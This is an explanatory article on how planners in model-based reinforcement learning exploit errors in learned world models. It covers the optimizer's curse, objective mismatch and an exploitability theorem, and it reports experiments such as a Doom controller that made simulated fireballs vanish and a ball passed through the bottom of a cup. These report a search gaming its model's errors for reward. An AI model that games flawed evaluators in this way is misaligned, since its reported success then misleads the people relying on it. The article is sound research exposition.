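# How planners exploit errors in learned world models

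## Planning with a learned model of the world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score the results of its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns to predict what its actions will do, then searches those predictions for behaviour that should earn a high reward. Robots have learned to balance, race and stack blocks this way after only minutes of practice. A characteristic failure of this approach, which researchers now mostly call model exploitation, is that the search finds behaviour that looks good because the predictions are wrong.

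### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a kitchen. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the robot's joint angles and speed, the tilt of the cup, the motion of the coffee, and a chair in the way. An *action* is what the robot does in the next instant, such as the torque each motor applies, and this robot chooses one ten times a second. The *dynamics* are how actions change the state. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that real robots often cannot observe their state directly and have to infer it from sensors, but the basic theory leaves out this complication.

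Someone also has to define success by assigning a number, called a *reward*, to each step. Here the reward might be one point whenever the cup gets closer to the table and minus fifty for a spill. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The planner aims for a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. For γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, or one second of the robot's time; for γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or ten seconds. A spill three seconds from now counts about 4% as much as an immediate one in the first case and 74% as much in the second, so a robot with the shorter horizon may well run even if that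 leads to a spill.

### Learning a model and searching in it

Engineers who know the dynamics can compute good behaviour with classical planning methods. Nobody has a usable exact description of this cup, this floor and this arm, so the robot learns a model from experience. This *dynamics model*, or *world model*, is a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, sometimes along with the reward. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) notes that control engineers have long done the same thing under the name "system identification". The simplest model is a table of counts. If the robot has turned sharply with a full cup twenty times and spilled on fifteen of them, the table gives a 75% chance of a spill for that action in that state. Such tables grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state, which is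 one reason neural networks have largely replaced them.

Recent papers cite Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) for the newer name, "world model". The term now often refers to large systems that predict from images and video how a scene will evolve, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *RENEW* (2026) explains that a world model may also work on a compressed code for the state, predicting the next code instead of the full next state.

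Learning and searching usually alternate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, write the loop down as a short algorithm, which for the coffee robot would go roughly like this:

1. Act in the real kitchen and record every transition: the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed.
2. Fit the model f to all the transitions so far. A common way is to minimise the average of ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖², the squared distance between the next state s′ that occurred and the one the model predicts. A model that outputs probabilities maximises the probability of what occurred.
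3. Search in the model for behaviour with a high *predicted return*. This takes *rollouts*: start from some state, predict the next one, feed that prediction back in as the new starting point, and add up the discounted rewards along the way.
4. Carry out the behaviour in the kitchen, where it earns its *true return*, record what happens, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 fits the model to predict single steps from states the robot has visited. The search in step 3 then runs the model for many steps in a row, through whatever states the search reaches.

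There are two main ways to search. In *model predictive control*, the robot searches again at every step. It might try a thousand sequences of the next twenty actions in the model, pick the sequence with the best total, and carry out only its first action. A tenth of a second later, it checks where the cup actually is and starts over. *Dream-MPC* (2026) suggests that this replanning may help compensate for inaccuracies in the model. That seems right for small errors, since each search starts from a real state and discards the errors that built up in the last one. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot system that plans this way with predicted video. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the robot looks for actions whose predicted video ends close to it. Robots have folded shorts and put an apple on a plate using this method.

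The other way is to train a policy on rollouts, using the model as a simulator. The learning algorithm generates many imaginary crossings and shifts the policy towards whatever earned a high predicted return. Afterwards the robot follows the policy without searching when it acts. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm worked in roughly this way in 1990.

Here, *planner* means any procedure that searches for actions or a policy with a high predicted return. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Moerland and colleagues reserve "planning" for methods that compute a solution around the current state and then discard it, and they count planning over a learned model as model-based reinforcement learning only if the system also learns a policy or something like it. The broad sense is more useful here because a wrong prediction can mislead either kind of search.

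### What a model saves, and where it is accurate

Learned models are attractive because they reduce the need for real trials, which wear out the robot, leave spills to clean up, and can't run faster than real time. Imaginary crossings need only computation. Ibarz and colleagues compare two experiments in which robots learned to stack Lego blocks. A *model-free* method, which learns a policy directly from real experience without learning to predict what will happen, needed a little over two hours of practice, while a comparable experiment with learned models took about ten minutes. They add that the gap tends to narrow when the task varies more. In *Model-based reinforcement learning*, a later explainer, Janner (2020) reports that the method he and his colleagues developed matched the best model-free algorithms in simulated control tasks, often with a tenth of the data.

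This benefit depends on the model being accurate, but the training data constrain the model only near the transitions they contain. Many different functions fit those transitions closely but disagree elsewhere, and which of them the trained model matches far from the data is close to arbitrary. Janner and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy falls off by training a model on data from one policy, then continuing to change the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the new policy moved away from the old one, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data, so models do generalise to some extent beyond their training data. That measurement covers only single-step predictions. Over a long rollout, small errors compound because each slightly wrong prediction can carry the next one further from the data.

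The model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different treatment. The coffee may slosh a little differently on each crossing because the floor is uneven in ways the robot's sensors cannot detect. This randomness in the environment is sometimes called *aleatoric uncertainty*. A model can represent it by predicting a spread of outcomes, but more crossings would not remove it. If the robot has never carried a full cup at speed, the model's prediction for that case is uncertain because data is missing. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and a few fast crossings would reduce it. A planner can safely average over aleatoric uncertainty if the predicted spread is right, but where epistemic uncertainty is high, the prediction itself may be badly wrong.

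*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) was an early and influential attempt to include epistemic uncertainty in planning. Its model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess for every input, together with a margin of error that widens farther from the data. PILCO starts with random actions, fits the model, and carries the uncertainty forward through each step of the predicted future. It then uses these uncertain predictions to improve the policy, runs one real trial and refits the model. On a physical cart with a pendulum hanging from it, PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart back and forth. It needed 17.5 seconds of experience in total, at most a tenth of what any earlier method had needed to learn the task from scratch.

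Deisenroth and Rasmussen then repeated the exercise in simulation, keeping the model's best guess but discarding its margin of error, and learning failed. The first random trials had produced no states near the upright position, so the planner had to rely on predictions far from any data. There the model returned an uninformative default, with nothing to mark it as one. This single comparison on one task shows that the same model can succeed or fail depending on whether the planner accounts for the model's uncertainty. It does not show a planner drawn towards errors, because the predictions that caused the failure were uninformative rather than overly optimistic. PILCO's own treatment of uncertainty was also imperfect, because it treats the model's error as fresh noise at each step, when a wrong model is wrong in the same direction every time. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged that this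 can understate the uncertainty.

### Learning with and without new data

In *online* learning, the robot keeps collecting data and refitting the model as it acts. If the model wrongly predicts that the coffee will stay in the cup at a sprint, the robot sprints, the coffee spills, and the transition enters the dataset. After the next fit, the model predicts a spill. Each failure provides data that corrects the model, but the robot has to fail to collect it.

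*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot, learned to race. In each round, the robot collected data under its current policy, a laptop added the data to the dataset, and a computing cluster trained the next policy in simulations that ran on the retrained model. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional model predictive controller. The retraining loop was not the only reason for this result, since the method also cut rollouts short wherever the model was too uncertain.

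*Offline* reinforcement learning has no such loop. The system must produce a policy from a fixed set of transitions, without trying anything out. *Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this is common in industry, where running an untrusted policy on real equipment can be dangerous. Suppose the coffee robot has only a log of a thousand careful crossings by a human operator. If the model fitted to that log predicts that sprinting is fine, nothing in the log contradicts it. Testing the model on held-out crossings would not reveal the error either, because nobody sprints in those. The log's *coverage*, the share of the relevant states and actions that it contains, stays poor however many careful crossings are added. If the planner chooses sprinting, the error will show up only when the robot is in use, if at all.

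### Names for the failure

Researchers described this problem before it had its current name. In control engineering, certainty equivalence means treating estimates of a model's parameters as if they were the true values (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015, *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*). Deisenroth and Rasmussen called the resulting problem *model bias* and traced it to papers from 1997. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) defines model bias more precisely as a problem that typically arises when a system selects one model from a large plausible set and then assumes with certainty that it is correct. The set of plausible models is larger when there is less data.

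Both terms place the fault in how heavily the planner relies on the model. *Planner overfitting*, a term Arumugam, Abel and colleagues used in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), emphasizes the search instead. They compare it to ordinary overfitting, where a learner with too many hypotheses to choose from fits chance patterns in a small dataset. A planner with too many plans to choose from can likewise fit the errors in its model. They built on 2015 work by Nan Jiang and colleagues.

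The term *model exploitation* came into general use a little later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) finds no single origin for it. According to that paper, researchers began writing about policies "exploiting" regions where a model is uncertain around 2018, and the fixed phrase came from the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues.

Definitions of exploitation still differ somewhat. Janner and colleagues, and later Frauenknecht and colleagues, use the gap between predicted and true return. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to their true returns. Suppose walking has a true return of 8 and sprinting 3. A model that predicts 13 for walking and 8 for sprinting overestimates both by 5, but a planner using it still walks. If the model predicts 8 and 12 instead, the planner sprints.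 The term usually means both that the planner picks a behaviour because of an error in the model and that the behaviour then does worse than predicted.

A planner that searches a learned model for the highest predicted return tends to choose behaviour whose return the model overestimates. In the real environment, the actual return is lower than predicted, sometimes far lower. This tendency is strongest where data are sparse and nothing limits the search.

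## Why choosing the best-looking plan selects the model's errors

A planner can favour its model's errors even if the model's predictions are not too high on average. Suppose the coffee robot compares ten ways of crossing the kitchen, all with a true return of 10. The model predicts 10 for each, plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so any single prediction is as likely to be too low as too high. The planner takes the crossing with the highest prediction, which will nearly always be one where the noise was positive. On average, the chosen crossing has a predicted return of about 11.5, although its true return is still 10.

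Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, written for decision analysts, who rank investments and projects by estimated value. They showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. Choosing the option with the highest estimate is enough to cause this shortfall, even if every estimate is unbiased.

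With 1,000 equally good crossings, the average winning prediction rises to about 13.2, and with a million to about 14.9. For independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the excess over the true value of 10 grows roughly like σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of candidates. (The formula runs a little high at these sizes, giving 3.7 for 1,000 candidates when the exact figure is 3.2.) Going from ten candidates to a million only about triples the excess. So far the error does no harm, because every crossing is worth the same.

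Real plans differ in value, and the larger the differences are compared with the noise, the less the chosen plan's true value tends to fall short of its estimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports results for three options and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, it drops to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave a shortfall of only 0.22 at one standard deviation because of a simulation error.) But a good search tends to remove the large differences. It discards clearly bad plans early and spends the rest of its effort among near-ties, as *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues,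 2026) points out, and small errors then determine which plan is chosen.

### When the wrong plan wins

The curse becomes serious when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 crossings. Of these, 990 are familiar, meaning they resemble crossings in the training data. Each has a true return of 10, which the model predicts with noise of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar sprints with a true return of 8, which the model predicts with noise of 3. The predictions are still unbiased for every plan, and the model correctly rates the sprints as worse on average.

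The highest prediction among the 990 familiar plans will be about 10.3. Each of the ten sprints has a 22% chance of beating that, because its noise only has to exceed 2.3, which is less than one standard deviation. The chance that none of them beats it is about 0.78¹⁰, or 8%. So an unfamiliar plan wins about 92% of the time, even though unfamiliar plans make up only 1% of the candidates and every one of them is worse than every familiar plan.

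A longer search makes this worse. The table keeps the same proportion of sprints and changes only how many plans the planner compares.

| Plans compared | Chance that a sprint wins | Winner's average predicted return | Winner's average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 sprint) | 23% | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 (10 sprints) | 92% | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 (100 sprints) | over 99.9% | 15.5 | 8.0 |

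Someone who watched only the predicted return would conclude that the extra computation was paying off handsomely.

A short derivation shows what the loss depends on. Write J(p) for the true return of a plan p, Ĵ(p) for its predicted return, and e(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p) for the model's error. Let p̂ be the plan with the highest predicted return and p\* the plan with the highest true return. Since the planner preferred p̂, we have Ĵ(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(p\*), which is the same as J(p̂) + e(p̂) ≥ J(p\*) + e(p\*). Rearranged:

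J(p\*) − J(p̂) ≤ e(p̂) − e(p\*)

The left side is the *regret*, the true return that the planner gave up by choosing p̂. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *SAFER* for a planner that drives a simulated car. They concluded that the errors at just two plans, the chosen one and the best one, limit the regret. They also concluded that if the model is unbiased for each fixed plan, e(p\*) averages out to zero, so the planner overestimates its chosen plan on average by at least the average regret. In the example with 1,000 crossings, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by about 4.5, and the regret is about 1.8.

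Inferring exploitation from an overestimate is risky, because a planner may overestimate its chosen plan for reasons that have little to do with choosing it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports a test of whether a gradient-based planner exploits a model more than planners that sample plans at random. Every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return by about 2, and the gap was nearly the same for all of them (2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon). The training method also sets its value estimates high on purpose. The comparison gave no evidence that the gradient-based planner exploited the model more. To show exploitation, an experimenter has to show that the search made the gap larger or led to a worse choice.

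Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisy estimates less weight. Suppose the robot's designers expect crossings to return about 9, give or take 1. A sprint with a predicted return of 12.6 and noise of 3 then gets an adjusted estimate of about 9.4, while a familiar crossing predicted at 10.3 with noise of 0.1 stays at about 10.3, so the planner chooses the familiar crossing. If all the predictions were equally noisy, the adjustment would correct the forecast but leave the ranking unchanged, because it would move every prediction the same fraction of the way toward 9.

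So the remedy helps a planner choose only if the planner knows which predictions are noisy, and an ordinary neural network outputs a prediction without indicating how noisy it is. The remedy also needs a prior, and commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that it is often unclear which prior to use and that a bad one may just hide old mistakes.

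### What more search does in practice

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested how more search affects planners that work from images, using two published world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. The planner receives a picture of the goal, predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The researchers call this distance the cost, so a low cost corresponds to a high return.

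In PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the models' errors are small. A search four times as large raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. In Metaworld, where a simulated arm opens doors and moves objects, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the changes in predicted cost were almost uncorrelated with the changes in real cost (−0.10 and −0.02 for the two models). The number of solved tasks fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could easily be chance.

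In Metaworld, the cost measure separated successes from failures almost perfectly when Jia and colleagues computed it on what really happened, but barely better than chance when they computed it on the model's predictions. They also scored action sequences known to solve each task. These had a real cost of zero, but their average cost under the model's predictions was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

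PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so Jia and colleagues also kept PushT fixed and degraded only the model, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. With the original DINO-WM, the model rated a failing plan at least as highly as the known solution in 22% of the planner's failures. In the rest, the model rated the known solution higher, but the search missed it. With parameters stored at 4 bits, the share rose from 22% to 91%. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy, and not something peculiar to the task, determines whether the planner fails mostly because the search misses good plans or because the model rates bad ones too highly.

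These results are milder than those in the table of sprints. In Metaworld, more search mostly stopped helping but did not clearly do harm, possibly because many of the extra candidates were no worse in reality than the plans they displaced. In another Metaworld test, the model chose among segments of recorded demonstrations, and the outcome depended on how well it ranked them. More demonstrations raised DINO-WM's success rate from 47% to 63% on the tasks where its ranking was most accurate, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on the tasks where its ranking was least accurate.

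Arumugam and colleagues had already described this trade-off in a theorem about sets of policies. Suppose a planner may choose only from a restricted set. Its loss, compared with the best policy of all, is at most

(best true return overall − best true return in the set) + 2 × (largest error in the set).

Here the error is the absolute gap between a policy's predicted and true return. Adding policies to the set can only shrink the bracketed shortfall or leave it unchanged, since a new policy may be better than the existing ones, but the largest error may grow and cannot fall, since a new policy's return may be predicted less accurately. The theorem gives an upper limit, so it shows that a wider search can weaken the guarantee, but not that it will lose more.

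### Why the largest errors are far from the data

The sprint example assumed that the model is much noisier for unfamiliar plans, which is usually a fair assumption for neural networks. Training reduces the average error over the recorded transitions. Unrecorded transitions don't count toward that average, so predictions far from the data are close to arbitrary.

The way robots collect data adds to the problem. In classical system identification, engineers try to drive the machine through its whole range before they build a model. In model-based reinforcement learning, most of the data instead lie along the paths that the current policy takes towards its goal, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on such data for cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and then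 tested the predictions on a grid of points spread over all states and actions. As training went on, the error on the grid soon climbed, even while the error on data like the training data was still slowly falling.

The sprint example treats the errors of different plans as independent, but a real network gives similar plans similar predictions, so similar plans tend to share an error. A thousand slightly different sprints may amount to only a handful of independent draws, and the σ√(2 log N) rule will then exaggerate the effect of a long search. But shared errors also mean that the network overrates whole regions of similar plans, which are easier for a search to find than a single overrated plan. A planner that improves its plan step by step can move towards such a region from some distance away.

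Far from the data, the model can underrate plans as well as overrate them. If it wrongly rates a sprint at 3 while a crossing rated at 10 is available, the planner still picks the crossing. The robot never tries the sprint, so the online loop of acting and refitting never corrects the prediction. Overestimates tend to get tested, but an excellent plan that the model underrates may go unused indefinitely.

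### Why a low average error gives no protection

In the example with 1,000 crossings, the model's predictions are off by only about 0.1 on average, or 1% of the return, but for the crossing the planner picks, the average overestimate is 4.5.

Lambert and colleagues call the general problem *objective mismatch*. Researchers train a model to make accurate one-step predictions, hoping that a planner will earn high reward with it. To measure how closely prediction accuracy and reward are related, Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they recorded the likelihood, the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the reward a planner earned with it.

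In cartpole, the correlation between likelihood and reward was 0.59 when likelihood was measured on an expert's data, 0.34 on data the learning algorithm had collected for itself, and −0.06 on data from the whole range of states. In half cheetah, the corresponding figures were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19. Better prediction often went with better control, but only loosely, and the expert's data gave the strongest correlation in cartpole and the weakest in half cheetah.

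Lambert and colleagues also set out to build a model that predicts well but leads to bad plans. They started from a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the expert's score of just over 179. They then used an optimizer to adjust only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the model's likelihood. The planner's reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same as before, except for a spike around the 25th step. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist very close to good ones but is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. The researchers also tried giving more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance.

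Better prediction does not always lead to better plans, partly because a planner only compares plans. An error that raises every predicted return by the same amount does not affect its choice, so training that removes the error improves the accuracy score but not the choice of plan. Lu and colleagues tested this with recent image-based models by fixing a set of candidate plans, carrying out each one in the simulator, and checking which plan each model would have picked. They trained six published models further with each of three methods. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7.

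In two of the cases, retraining reduced prediction error by 23%. This closed half the gap between the original model's choices and those of a model with perfect foresight on PushT, but none of it on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The retrained cube model chose a different plan in 80% of situations, but its choice was better in only 13%, worse in 16%, and tied in the rest. Lu and colleagues then measured the part of the error that can reorder plans. Reductions in this part tracked improvements in choices more closely (rank correlation 0.82) than reductions in total prediction error did (0.61). A model with large errors may therefore still be good for planning if all the candidate plans share those errors.

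A second model, fitted to separate data, can be used to check the plans chosen with the first. This works if the errors are independent noise, because the second model is then unlikely to make the same ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the check can fail badly when the errors are systematic. Most modern learning methods use regularisation, which pulls predictions towards a default value where data are thin. The resulting bias is small on the historical data but can be large for the decisions an optimizer selects. Two models with the same regularisation are likely to share this bias, however carefully the data are split.

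Bastani and colleagues tested this on the assignment of refugees to cities, which aims to raise employment. They built a synthetic version, closely matched to the real setting, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard evaluation method still reported stable gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that published studies had claimed for the real problem. They found that 53 of 55 recent management science papers on data-driven decisions had evaluated their policies this way. The result discredits the evaluation method but doesn't show whether the real assignment systems work. (After seeing the critique, the researchers behind one of those systems produced new estimates that do not rely on a model.) The assignments are also one-off decisions, so the effect can occur without long rollouts in which errors accumulate.

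### When a wrong model must misrank policies

All of this depends on how a model's errors are distributed. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues asked more generally whether a model can be wrong without ever ranking two policies in the wrong order.

Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies and a given reward, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

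J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Their main theorem states that a wrong model is always exploitable in this sense, provided that three conditions hold:

- The policy set is rich enough. A policy here assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the set must contain at least one policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing those probabilities (in mathematical terms, it must contain an open set). The set of all policies qualifies, but a list of ten does not.
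- Neither the model nor reality gives every policy the same return.
- The model and reality do not rank the policies identically.

The last condition exempts some models that are wrong. In one small example, Bhamidipaty and colleagues mixed 30% pure randomness into the true transition probabilities. The resulting model was wrong about nearly every transition, but it still ranked all the policies they compared in the correct order.

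Even with that exemption, the theorem is informative, because a model can rank policies differently without reversing any pair. It can treat two policies as tied when one is really better. A cautious model, for example, might rank the good policies correctly and lump all the bad ones together. The theorem rules this out on rich sets of policies, where any difference in ranking, even over a tie, implies that the model reverses the order of some pair.

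Suppose the coffee robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities: x, the probability of slowing down at the corner, and y, the probability of speeding up on the straight. Near the current policy, the true return rises by 2 per unit of x and by 1 per unit of y. The model predicts a rise of 1 per unit of x and 2 per unit of y. The model is right that increasing either probability helps, but if y goes up by 0.1 and x goes down by 0.1, the predicted return rises by 0.1 while the true return falls by 0.1. The old and new policies then form a reversed pair. A direction like this exists whenever the model's gradient and the true gradient point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

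A model can avoid reversed pairs only if the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the set. The rest of the proof shows that the rankings must then be identical. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and the values of such a function in any small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients point the same way throughout any small region, they do so across the whole space. A model that misranks any policies therefore has reversed pairs in every region, not just among terrible policies that no planner would consider. The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies within a small margin of the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies.

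Small, finite sets of policies can be safe from errors in the model's dynamics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two states in which one policy earns a reward at every step, another never earns any, and a third earns a reward in only one state. No mistake about the dynamics can change how these policies rank. There is no known general test for whether a finite set has this property.

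The theorem's proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions, while a robot's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously. The proof also doesn't establish how large the reversals can be. In two three-state examples with a maximum possible return of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, meaning that one policy could be better by about that much in the model while the other was better by about that much in reality. But those wrong models came from a computer search through random transition tables, so the figures don't show how large reversals would be in learned models. The possible size also depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

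The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it. In the example with the corner and the straight, a planner that follows the model's gradient raises y twice as fast as x. For each 0.1 it adds to x, it adds 0.2 to y, and the true return rises by 0.4. The planner is therefore improving the policy even though the model is exploitable at that point. Experiments are needed to show whether planners that search learned models encounter reversals that substantially lower the true return.

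## Experiments in which planners exploited their models

In the best-known case, from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a level of the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only step left, step right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

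A random policy first played 10,000 games to supply training data. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved controllers inside this model over many generations, favouring the variants that survived longest. They put the best controller into the real game only after this process was finished.

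In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) explain that the Doom controller received the compressed frame together with the world model's *hidden state*, the memory that the network updates at every step. The hidden state made up 1,024 of the controller's 1,088 inputs. In the real game, it only records what has happened, and the game's own code determines when a monster fires. In the learned model, the network computes the next frame, including any fireballs, from the hidden state. The controller's movements change the hidden state, so a search over controllers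 can find movements that lead to hidden states from which no fireball follows. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player the game engine's internal memory, which no Doom player has. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much access to the hidden state contributed.

### Making the model less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. Their model outputs a mixture of five bell curves over possible next frames, and the simulation draws one outcome from the mixture. This suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the draw almost always gives the most likely outcome. Above 1, unlikely outcomes come up more often than the model's probabilities imply, so fireballs fly less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible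 reason.

They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations across games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
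| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The gap at 0.10 is very large, but the controller did not need a clever strategy to produce it. At any moment a monster is more likely to hold fire than to shoot, so a model that always follows the most likely outcome never produces a fireball, whatever the player does. Almost any controller survives in such a model, so evolution has little to select for. The resulting controller did about as well as random play in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as worse than random, but with spreads this wide, a difference of 17 steps could easily be chance. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because there the search had to find a particular error.

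Anyone who compared the five controllers by their scores in the model would have picked the worst or nearly the worst. The score in the model falls as the temperature rises, while the real score peaks at a temperature of 1.15. Above that, the real score drops because the model is so random that the level becomes too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game.

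Scores also varied widely between games. At a temperature of 1.15, the standard deviation was 556 around an average of 1,092, so many games ended far earlier than the average suggests. The average over 100 games is uncertain by about 56 steps, so this controller is probably better than the one trained at 1.00. But the standard deviations do not show how much the scores would change if Ha and Schmidhuber repeated the training from a different random start, so the table is only weak evidence of exactly which temperature works best. The drop in scores at low temperatures is much too large to be explained by the choice of random start.

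### Watching the two scores move apart

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) tracked predicted and real performance during the search, whereas the Doom table compares finished controllers. The tasks involved making simulated bodies move forward, including a swimmer, the half cheetah and a humanoid. The basic method is the usual loop of acting, refitting the model and improving the policy inside it. Each round of policy training continues until the predicted return stops rising.

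On the swimmer task with a single model, predicted performance rose during each round of policy training while real performance fell. The model stays fixed within a round, so the change in the policy must have caused both trends. This is better evidence of exploitation than a large gap between predicted and real performance at the end of training.

Kurutach and colleagues note that testing the model on held-out data offers little protection, because the search moves to states unlike those in the data. They also tried stopping the search early, based on how the policy performed from held-out starting states. This was not enough, because the same model computed the score, which tended to contain the same errors. Their solution was to train the policy on several models instead of one.

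The basic method also had an optimisation problem. It calculated policy updates by tracing the effect of each action back through every step of the model, and over long rollouts the resulting gradients can become extremely large or shrink almost to zero. When the researchers kept the single model but switched to an algorithm that uses it only to generate rollouts, learning became more stable and the final policies were much better. Model-based learning can therefore also fail because of poor optimisation, even if the model has errors that a better optimiser would exploit.

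In a further test, they stopped each round of policy training according to the policy's real performance. This was not the best rule, although it prevents the policy from getting worse unnoticed. They concluded that it was too cautious and let the policy explore too little, so the data it collected produced a poor model. Some behaviour that a model overestimates the value of is worth trying when the next round of training can use the result.

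### A ball through the bottom of a cup

Planners that search again at every step can exploit their models too. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, studied this on five simulated tasks. In one, a ball hangs from a cup on a string, and the planner has to swing the ball up and catch it. The planner often tried to get the ball in through the bottom of the cup.

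The training data came from five stages in the training of another learning algorithm and ranged from random movements to near-perfect play, so they were not especially poor. The model had also learned that cups are solid. When Lutter and colleagues gave it action sequences that did not come from a planner, it predicted the collisions between ball and cup. It failed to predict the collision only for action sequences that the planner found.

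They concluded that the problem arises near abrupt changes in the dynamics. The ball follows a smooth curve until it touches the cup, then reverses direction almost at once. A neural network usually approximates such a jump with a steep but continuous change, which probably leaves a narrow range of positions and speeds where the predicted push from the cup is too weak to stop the ball. Recorded trajectories rarely fall in that range, so the error hardly affects the model's average accuracy. But a planner that compares 200 candidate action sequences at a time has a good chance of finding the error, and sequences that exploit it score highly because going through the bottom of the cup is a shortcut to the goal.

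In the same task, average accuracy had little to do with preventing exploitation. Lutter and colleagues trained models that predict at different time steps, and only a coarse time step led to high reward with the ball and cup, even though the model using it had ten times the prediction error of models with finer steps. They point out that the model only has to rule out the ball going through the cup, since the planner does not need the ball's exact path after a bounce.

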